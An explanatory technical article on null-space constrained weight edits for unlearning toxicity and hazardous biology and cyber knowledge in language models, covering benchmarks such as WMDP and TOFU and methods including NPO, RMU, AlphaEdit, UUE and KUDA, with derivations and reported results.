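# Null-space constrained edits for removing toxicity and hazardous knowledge from language models

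## How an edit can be confined to directions that ordinary text does not use

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, the target may be a private fact, a copyrighted novel, a tendency to produce abusive text, or technical detail that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Retraining on a cleaned corpus would be the surest remedy, but it costs about as much as the first training run. For hazardous science, nobody can list the documents to leave out, because the relevant facts are scattered across ordinary papers and code. Researchers therefore change the weights of the trained model.

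A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so a change that degrades its answers about engineered pathogens can also degrade its answers about vaccines, or its grammar. To avoid this, null-space constrained editing first measures which directions in a layer's input space ordinary text uses, then allows weight changes only along the remaining directions. Every method of this kind starts from a forget set of text, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The forget set might contain papers on pathogen engineering, or questions paired with the answers the model should no longer give. The retain set is often a sample of Wikipedia.

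### Measuring what went and what stayed

Most work on hazardous knowledge relies on the test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Questions about real weapons would spread dangerous knowledge, so the experts who wrote the set asked about its precursors, closely related topics and components. For instance, questions about making known pathogens more transmissible stand in for questions about designing new viruses. A score near 25%, the result of blind guessing, suggests that a model lacks the background for misuse, but a high score does not show whether it could put the pieces together in the right order. Li and colleagues tried unlearning only on biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that removing the chemistry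 knowledge was worth the loss of general ability.

A model that has lost all its knowledge also scores 25% on WMDP, so a second test is needed to measure what knowledge remains. The usual choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Two of them, virology and computer security, are closely related to the hazardous material, so they are useful for detecting unintended losses.

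The common test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. The model under test continues each opening, and an automatic classifier rates the continuation.

TOFU is an artificial test built from 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors exist only in the dataset, researchers can also train a reference model without any data about the forgotten ones, which provides a known right answer for comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an editing method called UUE, reports the two standard TOFU scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test between the outputs of the unlearned model and those of the reference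 model. A value near 1 means that the test finds no difference. Model utility averages nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

The methods that null-space editing competes with are forms of fine-tuning, that is, further training on a loss that penalises the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. Where training raises the log-probability of each next token, gradient ascent minimises

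L = E_forget [ Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) ],

with θ for the model's weights. This loss has no floor, and on its own it can wreck the model. A variant called gradient difference adds a term for the retain set, L_forget + α L_retain, where α sets the exchange rate between the two.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was built for a different job, learning from pairs of better and worse answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For unlearning, the better answer is typically a refusal such as "I don't know", and the worse one is the answer that should go. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the worse answer y:

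L = −(2/β) E_forget [ log σ( −β log( p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x) ) ) ],

where p_0 is the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. Once y has become much less likely than it used to be, this loss flattens out and the updates fade, so the model degrades more slowly than under gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP paper introduced, works on activations inside the network. With h_θ(x) for the activations of a chosen layer and h_0(x) for those of the original model, it minimises

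L = E_forget ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖².

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector u, scaled by a constant c. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text unchanged.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, object to the weight α that such losses share. The forgetting gradient may have a component that opposes retention, and α can change the relative size of the forgetting and retention gradients but not the direction of that component. This argument is right for a single training step. Over many steps, though, the retain term can repair some of the damage, at least on texts in the retain set, so the case for a hard constraint needs evidence from measured side effects as well as the geometric argument.

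### Keys and values in the feed-forward layer

To state the constraint one needs to know what a weight matrix does with its input. A transformer, the design behind current language models, carries one vector per token through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward layer takes its input x through two matrices with a nonlinear function f between them:

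k = f(W_in x),  v = W k.

Here k is the key, v the value, and W the last matrix of the layer.

The terms "key" and "value" come from an analogy with a lookup memory. The best-known evidence for it is in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They sampled 160 hidden units from a 16-layer model, ten per layer, and collected the 25 text openings that activated each unit most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every unit, such as sentences ending in a time range or passages about television shows. In the upper layers, the token that a unit promoted most strongly matched the actual next word of its top example up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% by chance, which is still far from a reliable lookup. A typical input activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction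 differed from that of every individual unit. Because a layer's output is a sum over many shared units, one stored entry is hard to change alone.

Here, as in the editing literature, "key" means the activation vector k that enters the last matrix, whereas Geva and colleagues use the word for a row of the first matrix. In an example from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the key encodes "the latest Olympic Game was held in" and the value encodes "Paris". Newer models such as Llama compute the key by multiplying the outputs of two parallel branches, but a last matrix still turns it into a value. UUE inserts an extra matrix just after the feed-forward layer and edits that matrix, so the layer's output serves as the key. The algebra below is the same.

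### Building the projector

An edit replaces W with W' = W + Δ. For any key k, the new output is Wk + Δk, so Δk is the whole effect of the edit on that key at that layer. The goal is to choose Δ so that the output changes for hazardous keys k_f but not for retained keys.

The method first runs the retain set through the unedited model and records every key at the layer in question. These keys form the columns of a d × n matrix K_R, where d is the dimension of a key and n is the number of samples. Full protection would require ΔK_R = 0, so each row of Δ would need to be orthogonal to every retained key. The directions orthogonal to all retained keys form their null space (strictly, the left null space of K_R).

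K_R is awkward to handle, since n may be very large; in *AlphaEdit* Fang and colleagues encode 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The d × d matrix G = K_R K_Rᵀ holds all the necessary information. For any vector x,

xᵀ G x = ‖K_Rᵀ x‖²,

so Gx = 0 exactly when x is orthogonal to every retained key. The same identity gives the eigenvalues of G a plain meaning. If u is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue equals the sum of (k·u)² over all retained keys: the total energy that ordinary text puts into direction u.

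Next one sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, keeps those whose eigenvalue lies below a threshold γ, and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix U_0. These span the near-null subspace, and the projector onto it is

P = U_0 U_0ᵀ.

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies in the near-null subspace and deletes the rest. The constrained edit is W' = W + ΔP. On a retained key it acts only through Pk, which is small for the retain set as a whole. How small follows from the eigenvalues:

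‖ΔP K_R‖² = trace(ΔP G P Δᵀ) ≤ γ ‖ΔP‖², hence ‖ΔP K_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖ΔP‖,

where ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the discarded directions include every one with a nonzero eigenvalue, the left side is exactly zero. Otherwise ΔP K_R ≈ 0, with an error that grows with the threshold and with the size of the edit.

The same projection also limits how much hazardous knowledge the edit can remove. The edit acts on a hazardous key k_f only through P k_f, so if P k_f = 0, no choice of Δ changes the output for that key, and the stored association stays in the weights. Wang and colleagues state this limit in the UUE paper.

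The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) projected each update into the near-null space of the features from earlier tasks. They proved that if the null spaces are exact at every layer, the network's outputs on the old data do not change. In *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to forgetting in image classifiers. They projected the forgetting gradient away from the directions that images of the remaining classes occupy.

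The 2021 proof works layer by layer. If the first edited layer produces the same outputs as before on the old data, the next layer receives the same inputs as before, so the keys recorded from the unedited model are still correct. The same argument applies to each later layer. With a near-null subspace, each edited layer passes a small error to the next. The bound above covers a single layer, not the combined effect of these errors on the network's output.

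### Where to put the threshold

With fewer samples than dimensions, an exact null space always exists, but only because the sample is small. With enough varied text, nearly every direction has some energy, so requiring exact zeros would leave few directions for the edit. In 2021, Wang and colleagues called it unrealistic to count on zero singular values, and instead kept all directions whose singular value was at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. In an image network trained on ImageNet, with a multiple of 50, the kept directions held under 5% of the total energy in every layer. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026), a later continual-learning paper, sets the cut-off as a fraction of the overall size of the inputs.

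Most methods for language models use an absolute threshold. *AlphaEdit* discards eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 10⁻², which is also UUE's default γ. In *KUDA*, Fang and colleagues set a threshold too, and they argue that hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap so much that a strict null space would block the forgetting. But they divide G by the number of samples, n, before decomposing it, so the same reported threshold may protect ordinary text to very different degrees in different papers. A threshold on the summed scale caps the combined squared disturbance of all retained keys, while one on the averaged scale caps the mean, so the combined disturbance may be n times as large. For example, a cut-off of 10⁻² on the sum over 100,000 keys corresponds to 10⁻⁷ on the average.

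### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose keys have three components and the retained keys span the first two axes. The null space is then the third axis, and P turns (a, b, c) into (0, 0, c). Let the hazardous key be k_f = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and let W k_f = v be the value to cancel.

The plain edit, Δ = −v k_fᵀ, changes the output for the hazardous key k_f from the unwanted value v to v − v = 0. The retained key (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with k_f, so the edit also shifts its output by −0.6v.

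The constrained edit may use only the third axis, where k_f has the component 0.8. Cancelling v therefore requires a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the edit is −v(0, 0, 1.25). On the hazardous key this gives −v · 1.25 · 0.8 = −v, which cancels v completely. On (1, 0, 0) it gives exactly 0. The edit is 1.25 times as large as the plain one, but the extra size does no harm in this example.

If the hazardous key lies much closer to ordinary text, at k_f = (0.995, 0, 0.1), only a tenth of its length lies along the free axis, so the constrained edit has to grow to −v(0, 0, 10). It still cancels v and leaves both retained axes alone. But for the harmless key (0, 0.999, 0.05), which the retain set did not include, the edit multiplies the small third component by 10 and moves the output by 0.5v in size. The plain edit −v(0.995, 0, 0.1) would move that output by only 0.005v, but it would shift the output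 for the retained key (1, 0, 0) by 0.995v. In this case, the constraint moves the damage from keys in the retain set to keys outside it.

In general, the smallest edit in the near-null subspace that cancels v has size ‖v‖ / ‖P k_f‖, so the bound on retained text is √γ ‖v‖ / ‖P k_f‖. With γ = 0.01 and ‖P k_f‖ = 0.1, the bound equals ‖v‖, which allows a combined shift on retained text as large as the value being deleted. Adding the stray key to the retain set once would not help either, because it contributes only 0.05² = 0.0025 of energy along the third axis. This is below the threshold, so the edit could still use a direction close to that axis.

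A penalty on the size of the edit offers partial protection. Suppose the method minimises ‖v + ΔP k_f‖² + λ‖ΔP‖² instead of requiring full cancellation. The solution then removes a fraction ‖P k_f‖² / (‖P k_f‖² + λ) of v. With λ = 0.01, the first hazardous key, whose free component is 0.8, still loses 98.5% of its value. The second loses only half, but its edit shrinks to −v(0, 0, 5), which moves the stray key by 0.25v. *AlphaEdit* and UUE both include such a penalty. When Wang and colleagues weakened UUE's penalty, forgetting became stronger and the retained scores fell. They attribute the loss to directions that the sampled retain set did not cover, which is also why the stray key moves.

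### How much the threshold and the sample matter in practice

Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold on the easiest TOFU task, where the small model Phi-1.5 has to forget 1% of the invented authors. Overlap in the table is the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of a reference answer the model reproduces. Before unlearning, the model's overlap was 0.953 on the authors to forget and 0.929 on the others.

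| Threshold γ | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.908 |

As expected from the algebra, a lower threshold leaves fewer directions for the edit and slightly weakens forgetting, while a higher one admits directions that ordinary text uses and lowers the retained scores. Both effects are small for a hundredfold range of thresholds, possibly because few eigenvalues lie between 0.001 and 0.1 in this model, so the projector hardly changes. The figures come from one model and one task, without error bars, so they are weak evidence for any default threshold.

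Using the projector matters more than choosing its exact cut-off. When the same team replaced P with the identity matrix and left the rest of UUE unchanged, utility and the overlap on retained authors both fell substantially. Forget quality also fell, even though the edit was less constrained.

They then reduced the number of Wikipedia passages in the retain set. The retained scores held up under moderate cuts and fell once the sample became very small, while forgetting hardly changed. The method can therefore work with less retain data, but the worked example shows why this result is limited. The utility score covers invented authors, real authors and world facts, and a Wikipedia sample represents questions of that kind well. Skills that Wikipedia represents badly, such as writing code or following long instructions, could get worse without changing that score.

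Choosing a retain set is even harder for hazardous knowledge. If the set contains harmless virology papers, the projector removes from the edit the directions that hazardous virology shares with them, and forgetting may stall. If it contains only general text, the edit can still use those shared directions and damages the model's knowledge of harmless virology. Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Li and colleagues collected special retain sets for biology and cybersecurity but used general Wikipedia text instead, because their method forgot better when the retained material was clearly different from the hazardous material. Retaining closely related text tended to teach the model the forgotten content again.

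### Projecting the output instead of the input

Everything so far restricts the keys on which an edit acts. A second family of methods works at the other end of the matrix. It looks for directions in a layer's output that carry the unwanted behaviour, such as a toxic subspace that separates toxic text from matched harmless text, and deletes them from whatever the layer produces. With Q for the projector onto the unwanted output directions, the edited matrix is

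W' = (I − Q)W, which is the same as Δ = −QW.

*ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025), a computer-vision paper, follows this pattern by removing a concept's space from a model's features without training.

The input-side constraint and output-side projection both use a projector. The first computes P from the retain set and uses it to restrict the input directions on which the edit can act, while the second computes Q from the unwanted material and uses it to select the output directions to remove. Output-side projection changes the output for a retained key k by −QWk, which is zero only if Wk has no component in the unwanted directions. The formula does not guarantee this, so any protection has to come from choosing Q well, for example by first removing from it whatever toxic and harmless text have in common.

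A projector's position in the product does not reliably show whether it is an input-side constraint. *KUDA* writes vectors as rows, so its projector appears to the left of the gradient, but it is computed from the keys of retained text and is an input-side constraint like the others.

In the three-dimensional example, an output-side edit would remove the direction of v from every output. It would cancel the hazardous value for k_f = (0.995, 0, 0.1) without any factor of 10, because the size of the edit no longer depends on how much k_f differs from ordinary keys. The retained key (1, 0, 0) would also lose the part of its value that lies along v. That part is probably large, since a linear map gives nearly equal keys nearly equal values unless it stretches the third axis strongly. An input-side constraint therefore works poorly when hazardous and ordinary text share keys, while an output-side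 projection works poorly when they share values. Toxicity is a manner of speaking that can appear after almost any prompt, so no small set of keys identifies it, and an output direction is the more natural target. A question about a particular pathogen produces fairly specific keys, which makes an input-side constraint more practical.

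## AlphaEdit: rewriting a fact as a refusal

Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit, the best-known input-side method for language models, to correct a model's wrong or outdated facts. Other researchers later used the same edit to delete knowledge by replacing an answer with "I don't know". AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method. Such methods find the layers where a model retrieves a fact and calculate a weight change for those layers, instead of fine-tuning the model.

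### From a fact to a weight change

Locate-then-edit methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lower Assam", "is located in the country of" and "India". An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object, say to "Romania".

To choose which layers to edit, researchers add noise to the model's internal vectors, restore the original vectors step by step, and select the feed-forward layers that matter most for recovering the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, these are layers 4 to 8. The method then starts from the layer's old output value v and uses gradient descent to find an addition δ that makes the model produce the new object. The target value is v* = v + δ.

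The remaining task is to find a weight change that turns the keys of these facts into their target values. Let K_1 hold the keys, V_1 the targets, and R = V_1 − WK_1 the gap between the targets and the current output. MEMIT, the older method that AlphaEdit modifies, minimises

‖ΔK_1 − R‖² + ‖ΔK_R‖²,

with K_R for the retained keys as before. The two terms compete, so MEMIT has to trade the new facts against the old ones. AlphaEdit drops the second term and restricts the edit to ΔP instead, using the Wikipedia-based projector P described above. Its full objective is

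‖ΔP K_1 − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP K_p‖².

The middle term limits the size of the edit. The last one protects earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix K_p.

The solution takes a few lines. Write X = ΔP. A projector satisfies P² = P and Pᵀ = P, so XP = X. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

(X K_1 − R) K_1ᵀ P + X + X K_p K_pᵀ P = 0,

and collecting the terms in X gives the update that AlphaEdit adds to W:

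X = R K_1ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K_1 K_1ᵀ P + I)⁻¹.

For a single fact with key k and no earlier edits, this reduces to r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), where r is the only column of R. The output for k then moves by ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²) times r, which is the partial correction from the worked example above with λ = 1.

The term for earlier edits matters because the projector does not account for them. Suppose two keys lie wholly in the near-null subspace, each has length 10, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. One belongs to an earlier edit, and a new edit has to change the output for the other by r. Without the term, the new edit would shift the earlier fact's output by about 0.5r. With it, the shift falls to about 0.006r, and the new fact receives 98.7% of its intended change instead of 99.0%.

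Since P does not depend on the facts being edited, researchers compute it once and reuse it. A batch of 100 edits on Llama 3 took 223 seconds, about as long as with MEMIT.

### What the reported gain measures

Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 36.7% over earlier locate-then-edit methods. They describe it in one place as the improvement from adding the projection to existing methods, and in another as a lead over the best competing methods. The individual scores are easier to interpret.

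The main experiment made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B and two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. Many of the edits came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. Efficacy on this test is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability. For example, after an edit that places the Mexican municipality of Acolman in Poland, the model should still place Guadalajara in Mexico.

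| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, before editing | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit's gain over MEMIT was very large on Llama 3, where MEMIT broke down over 2,000 edits and AlphaEdit did not. On GPT-J, MEMIT already inserted nearly every fact, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in specificity. Even with AlphaEdit, specificity on Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points, so the constraint only partially protected related facts. The protection also depends on the size of the retain sample. When Fang and colleagues cut the sample to a tenth, specificity fell further, from 67.9 to 56.1, while efficacy stayed above 95.

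AlphaEdit kept Llama 3 near its original scores on six tests of general language ability, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits. The scores of models edited with the competing methods were approaching zero after 2,000.

### How much the projector contributes

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the projector was responsible for these gains by switching it off in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They found almost no change in efficacy, generalisation or specificity. At AlphaEdit's default threshold, only a few dozen directions had enough energy for the method to exclude them, so the projector P was close to the identity matrix. The penalty on the size of the edit had a much larger effect. Raising its weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10 prevented the model from collapsing. When they lowered the threshold to make the projector stricter, specificity improved but efficacy and generalisation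 dropped sharply.

The projector may be weak because of the difference in scale described earlier, if AlphaEdit's code averages the matrix of retained keys over the sample instead of summing it.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the leak directly by computing how far the combined edits moved the outputs for the retained keys. It grew steadily over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. They attribute much of AlphaEdit's stability to the term for earlier edits. Without it, successive edits accumulate along directions that their keys share, and the total weight change grows until the model fails. They prove that the term reduces this total, assuming that successive edits do not work against each other.

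These results are for AlphaEdit at its usual settings. A null-space constraint can make a difference, as the projector did in UUE (described above), but AlphaEdit's good scores are weak evidence that its own projector contributed much to them.

### Reproduction on other models and over longer sequences

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan reran the original experiments with the published code. Their efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores closely matched the reported ones on all three models. For example, Llama 3 scored 99.3, 93.4 and 69.0 on CounterFact.

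The reproduction study did not match the two reported scores that depend on generated text. Fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself, was 8–15% lower than reported. Consistency, which compares the output with a reference article, was lower by a factor of about three to ten. Part of the gap probably comes from the test code, because the unedited models scored low too. Replacing the text generator brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and the cause is unknown. If the edit itself is responsible, the probability-based scores did not reflect serious damage, because they only compare two candidate answers.

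AlphaEdit also worked on some later models. Efficacy reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, 97.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and 91.7% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, although specificity on the smallest model fell from 85 to 60. Two models failed:

- **Gemma-2 2B** reached only 45% efficacy on CounterFact and under 1% on ZsRE, a question-answering set. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer, which rescales whatever the edit adds.
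- **Phi-3 3.8B** went from 46% to 49% on CounterFact. They suggest that its merged weight matrices confuse the code that locates facts. But its score before editing was already close to chance, against 8–22% for the other models, so the test may not have worked on this model at all.

Yang and colleagues found a milder weakness after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit inserted over 99% of the new facts into both Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B, but only 64% carried over to paraphrases on Qwen and 76% on Olmo.

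On longer sequences, efficacy fell to about 48–49% after 5,000 edits on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested, roughly what guessing between two answers would give. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98% and Llama 3 8B at 69%. Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an evaluation error, so the exact breaking point is uncertain.

The general-ability scores for Llama 3 8B also suggest a limit to AlphaEdit. After 10,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss in a Llama 3 model over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. By then, the directions in which the edited weight matrices act most strongly had rotated far from where they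 started.

Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, a safety test in which a model must refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. These edits all changed ordinary facts, so the result shows that heavy editing can damage safety behaviour, but not whether inserting refusals makes a model refuse too much.

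### Turning an edit into a deletion

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat deletion as a special case of editing. For each question in the forget set, they replace the original answer with an "empty" one, in practice a sentence such as "I don't know". The only change to AlphaEdit is that the target values in V_1 now lead to a refusal instead of a new fact.

The study compared five editing methods with four fine-tuning baselines. Among the editing methods, ROME and MEMIT change weights without a projector, AlphaEdit adds the projector, and GRACE and WISE store edits in a separate memory. The baselines were gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set. The study did not include NPO or RMU, the stronger methods described earlier. Its formula for DPO also omits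 DPO's frozen reference model and is ordinary training on refusals plus a retain term.

One dataset tests facts that the models learned in their original training. It contains 217 questions from the TOFU benchmark, mostly about people and places, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and 40 of them formed the forget set. The other dataset, PISTOL, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. The researchers first fine-tuned the models until they answered all of these correctly, then tried to make them forget 20. Neither dataset contains weapons knowledge.

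The table shows the ROUGE-1 score, the share of the words in the correct answer that the model reproduces. Each cell lists the score on forgotten questions, which should be low, and then the score on retained questions, which should be high. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.82 and Mistral 0.86 on the real-world questions, and both scored 1.0 on the contracts.

| Method | Llama 2, real-world facts | Mistral, real-world facts | Llama 2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
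|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | – | 0.00 / 0.00 | – |
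| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline, especially for pretrained knowledge. The Llama 2 results support this, since AlphaEdit removed most of the target answers and kept most of the others. The Mistral results are less favourable. On real-world facts, AlphaEdit has a combined score of 1.40, against 1.52 for gradient difference. Li and colleagues calculate this score as the retained score minus the forgotten score, plus 1, so 2 is ideal. A longer preprint of the same work, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), adds Llama 3.1 8B, on which AlphaEdit had the best combined score of the four methods tested, but the model still reproduced 0.52 of the target answers.

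AlphaEdit did badly on the contracts. Li and colleagues suggest the reason may be that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit's projector comes from general text, so it does not protect invented contracts, and questions about different contracts probably produce similar keys. An additional test in the preprint fits this explanation. After AlphaEdit removed 40 contract questions from Llama 2, the score on the remaining contracts fell to 0.01, but the score on real-world facts was still 0.73. On Mistral, however, both scores fell to 0.02, so the lack of contracts in the retained text cannot be the only problem.

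To save computing resources, the team set the sample size for the projector to 1,000, whereas Fang and colleagues had used 100,000 facts. A smaller sample lowers the specificity score in particular, so the study may understate how much AlphaEdit can preserve.

### Rephrased questions and larger forget sets

A deletion is of little use if it works for only one wording, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the 40 real-world questions, then tested the edited Llama 2 on the new versions. AlphaEdit's score on the forgotten answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14, a smaller increase than for gradient difference (0.30 to 0.42), WISE (0.28 to 0.46) or DPO (0.36 to 0.52).

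The experiments also varied the size of the forget set from 20 to 100 questions. With AlphaEdit, the score on forgotten answers was 0.19 for 20 questions, 0.08 for 40, 0.09 for 60 and 0.11 for 80, while the retained score stayed between 0.67 and 0.75. Gradient difference improved as the set grew. Its combined score was slightly higher than AlphaEdit's at 60 questions and slightly lower at 80. At 100, it removed every forgotten answer and had a retained score of 0.78. The ranking in the main comparison, which used 40 questions, therefore does not hold at every forget-set size.

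ROME and MEMIT, which had severely damaged the models, became competitive when Li and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt and gave the whole prompt a single refusal. With five questions per prompt, 80 deletions needed only 16 edits, and MEMIT's combined score rose to 1.632, against 1.636 for AlphaEdit. With ten per prompt, the edits no longer removed most of the answers. For a small deletion, making fewer edits helped about as much as switching to AlphaEdit.

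Removing hazardous knowledge would be a much larger job. The WMDP test alone has thousands of questions, and nobody has broken the material behind them down into subjects, relations and objects. Deleting it one fact at a time could take as many edits as it took for AlphaEdit's performance to degrade severely in the reproducibility study.

### Does the model learn to refuse or to forget?

Li and colleagues argue that a refusal is the natural target for an edit, because a model never trained on a fact should respond with "I don't know". But a model that still stores the fact can give the same response. Chat models already refuse many requests, so an edit may only need to link a question to that behaviour.

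AlphaEdit's method of computing its target allows this. The new value is v + δ, the old value plus a shift that makes the desired reply likely. The calculation doesn't require δ to cancel the part of v that led to "Jane Austen", only to outweigh it in the layers that follow. ZeroUnlearn, a later method, explicitly blocks the direction of the original answer.

The edit also works through particular keys, which depend heavily on the subject of the question. "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" has the novel as its subject, whereas "Which novels did Jane Austen write?" has the author. The two questions probably produce different keys, so a refusal attached to one may leave the other unaffected. Rephrased questions usually keep the same subject, so AlphaEdit's good result on them does not rule this out.

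The edited models did not always refuse. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, Llama 2 edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". To get better refusals, Li and colleagues had the model write a refusal for each question, naming the people or works involved, and used these as the editing targets. Twenty people rated the replies from 1 to 5. With these targets, AlphaEdit's average rating for trustworthiness rose from 1.88 to 2.01, still below the 2.56 for DPO. The tailored targets also lowered the score on rephrased questions from 0.21 to 0.10 in a test with 20 forgotten facts.

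An answer like "204 years ago" shows that the edit disrupted the path from the question to the name, but neither that answer nor a polite refusal is evidence that the edit removed the name from the weights. All the scores in this study come from asking the edited model questions, so they cannot distinguish removal from suppression. Telling the two apart requires a deliberate attempt to recover the original answer.

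## KUDA: removing biology and cyber hazards from selected layers

KUDA (Knowledge Unlearning by Deviating Representation) works directly from raw text, such as scientific papers and code, whereas AlphaEdit needs a list of separate facts. The two methods come from different teams, though both first authors are named Fang.

In KUDA, Fang and colleagues choose four neighbouring layers and fine-tune only the last feed-forward matrix W in each. The loss changes how the model represents hazardous text, and at every training step they project the gradient, on the input side of W, into the near-null subspace of ordinary text.

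### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

KUDA chooses its layers with causal tracing, which AlphaEdit also uses. Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, while the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but restore selected activations to their recorded values. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

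KUDA turns this into a causal-effect score for each component m (feed-forward or attention) in each layer l:

CE(m, l) = average of [ p_restored − p_noised ],

where p is the probability of the first token of the correct answer and the average runs over prompts and token positions. Feed-forward and attention parts get separate scores because both add their outputs to the same running vector, so a score for the whole layer would mix them.

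Fang and colleagues do not edit the attention weights because attention gathers context for every task. To check this choice, they also trained one attention matrix in the selected layers, the one that determines what each token passes on. Zephyr-7B then scored 33.1 on MMLU, against 57.1 with the feed-forward edit alone, and the edit removed less of its biology knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, removal improved by a point or less, while MMLU fell by a further 9 and 23 points.

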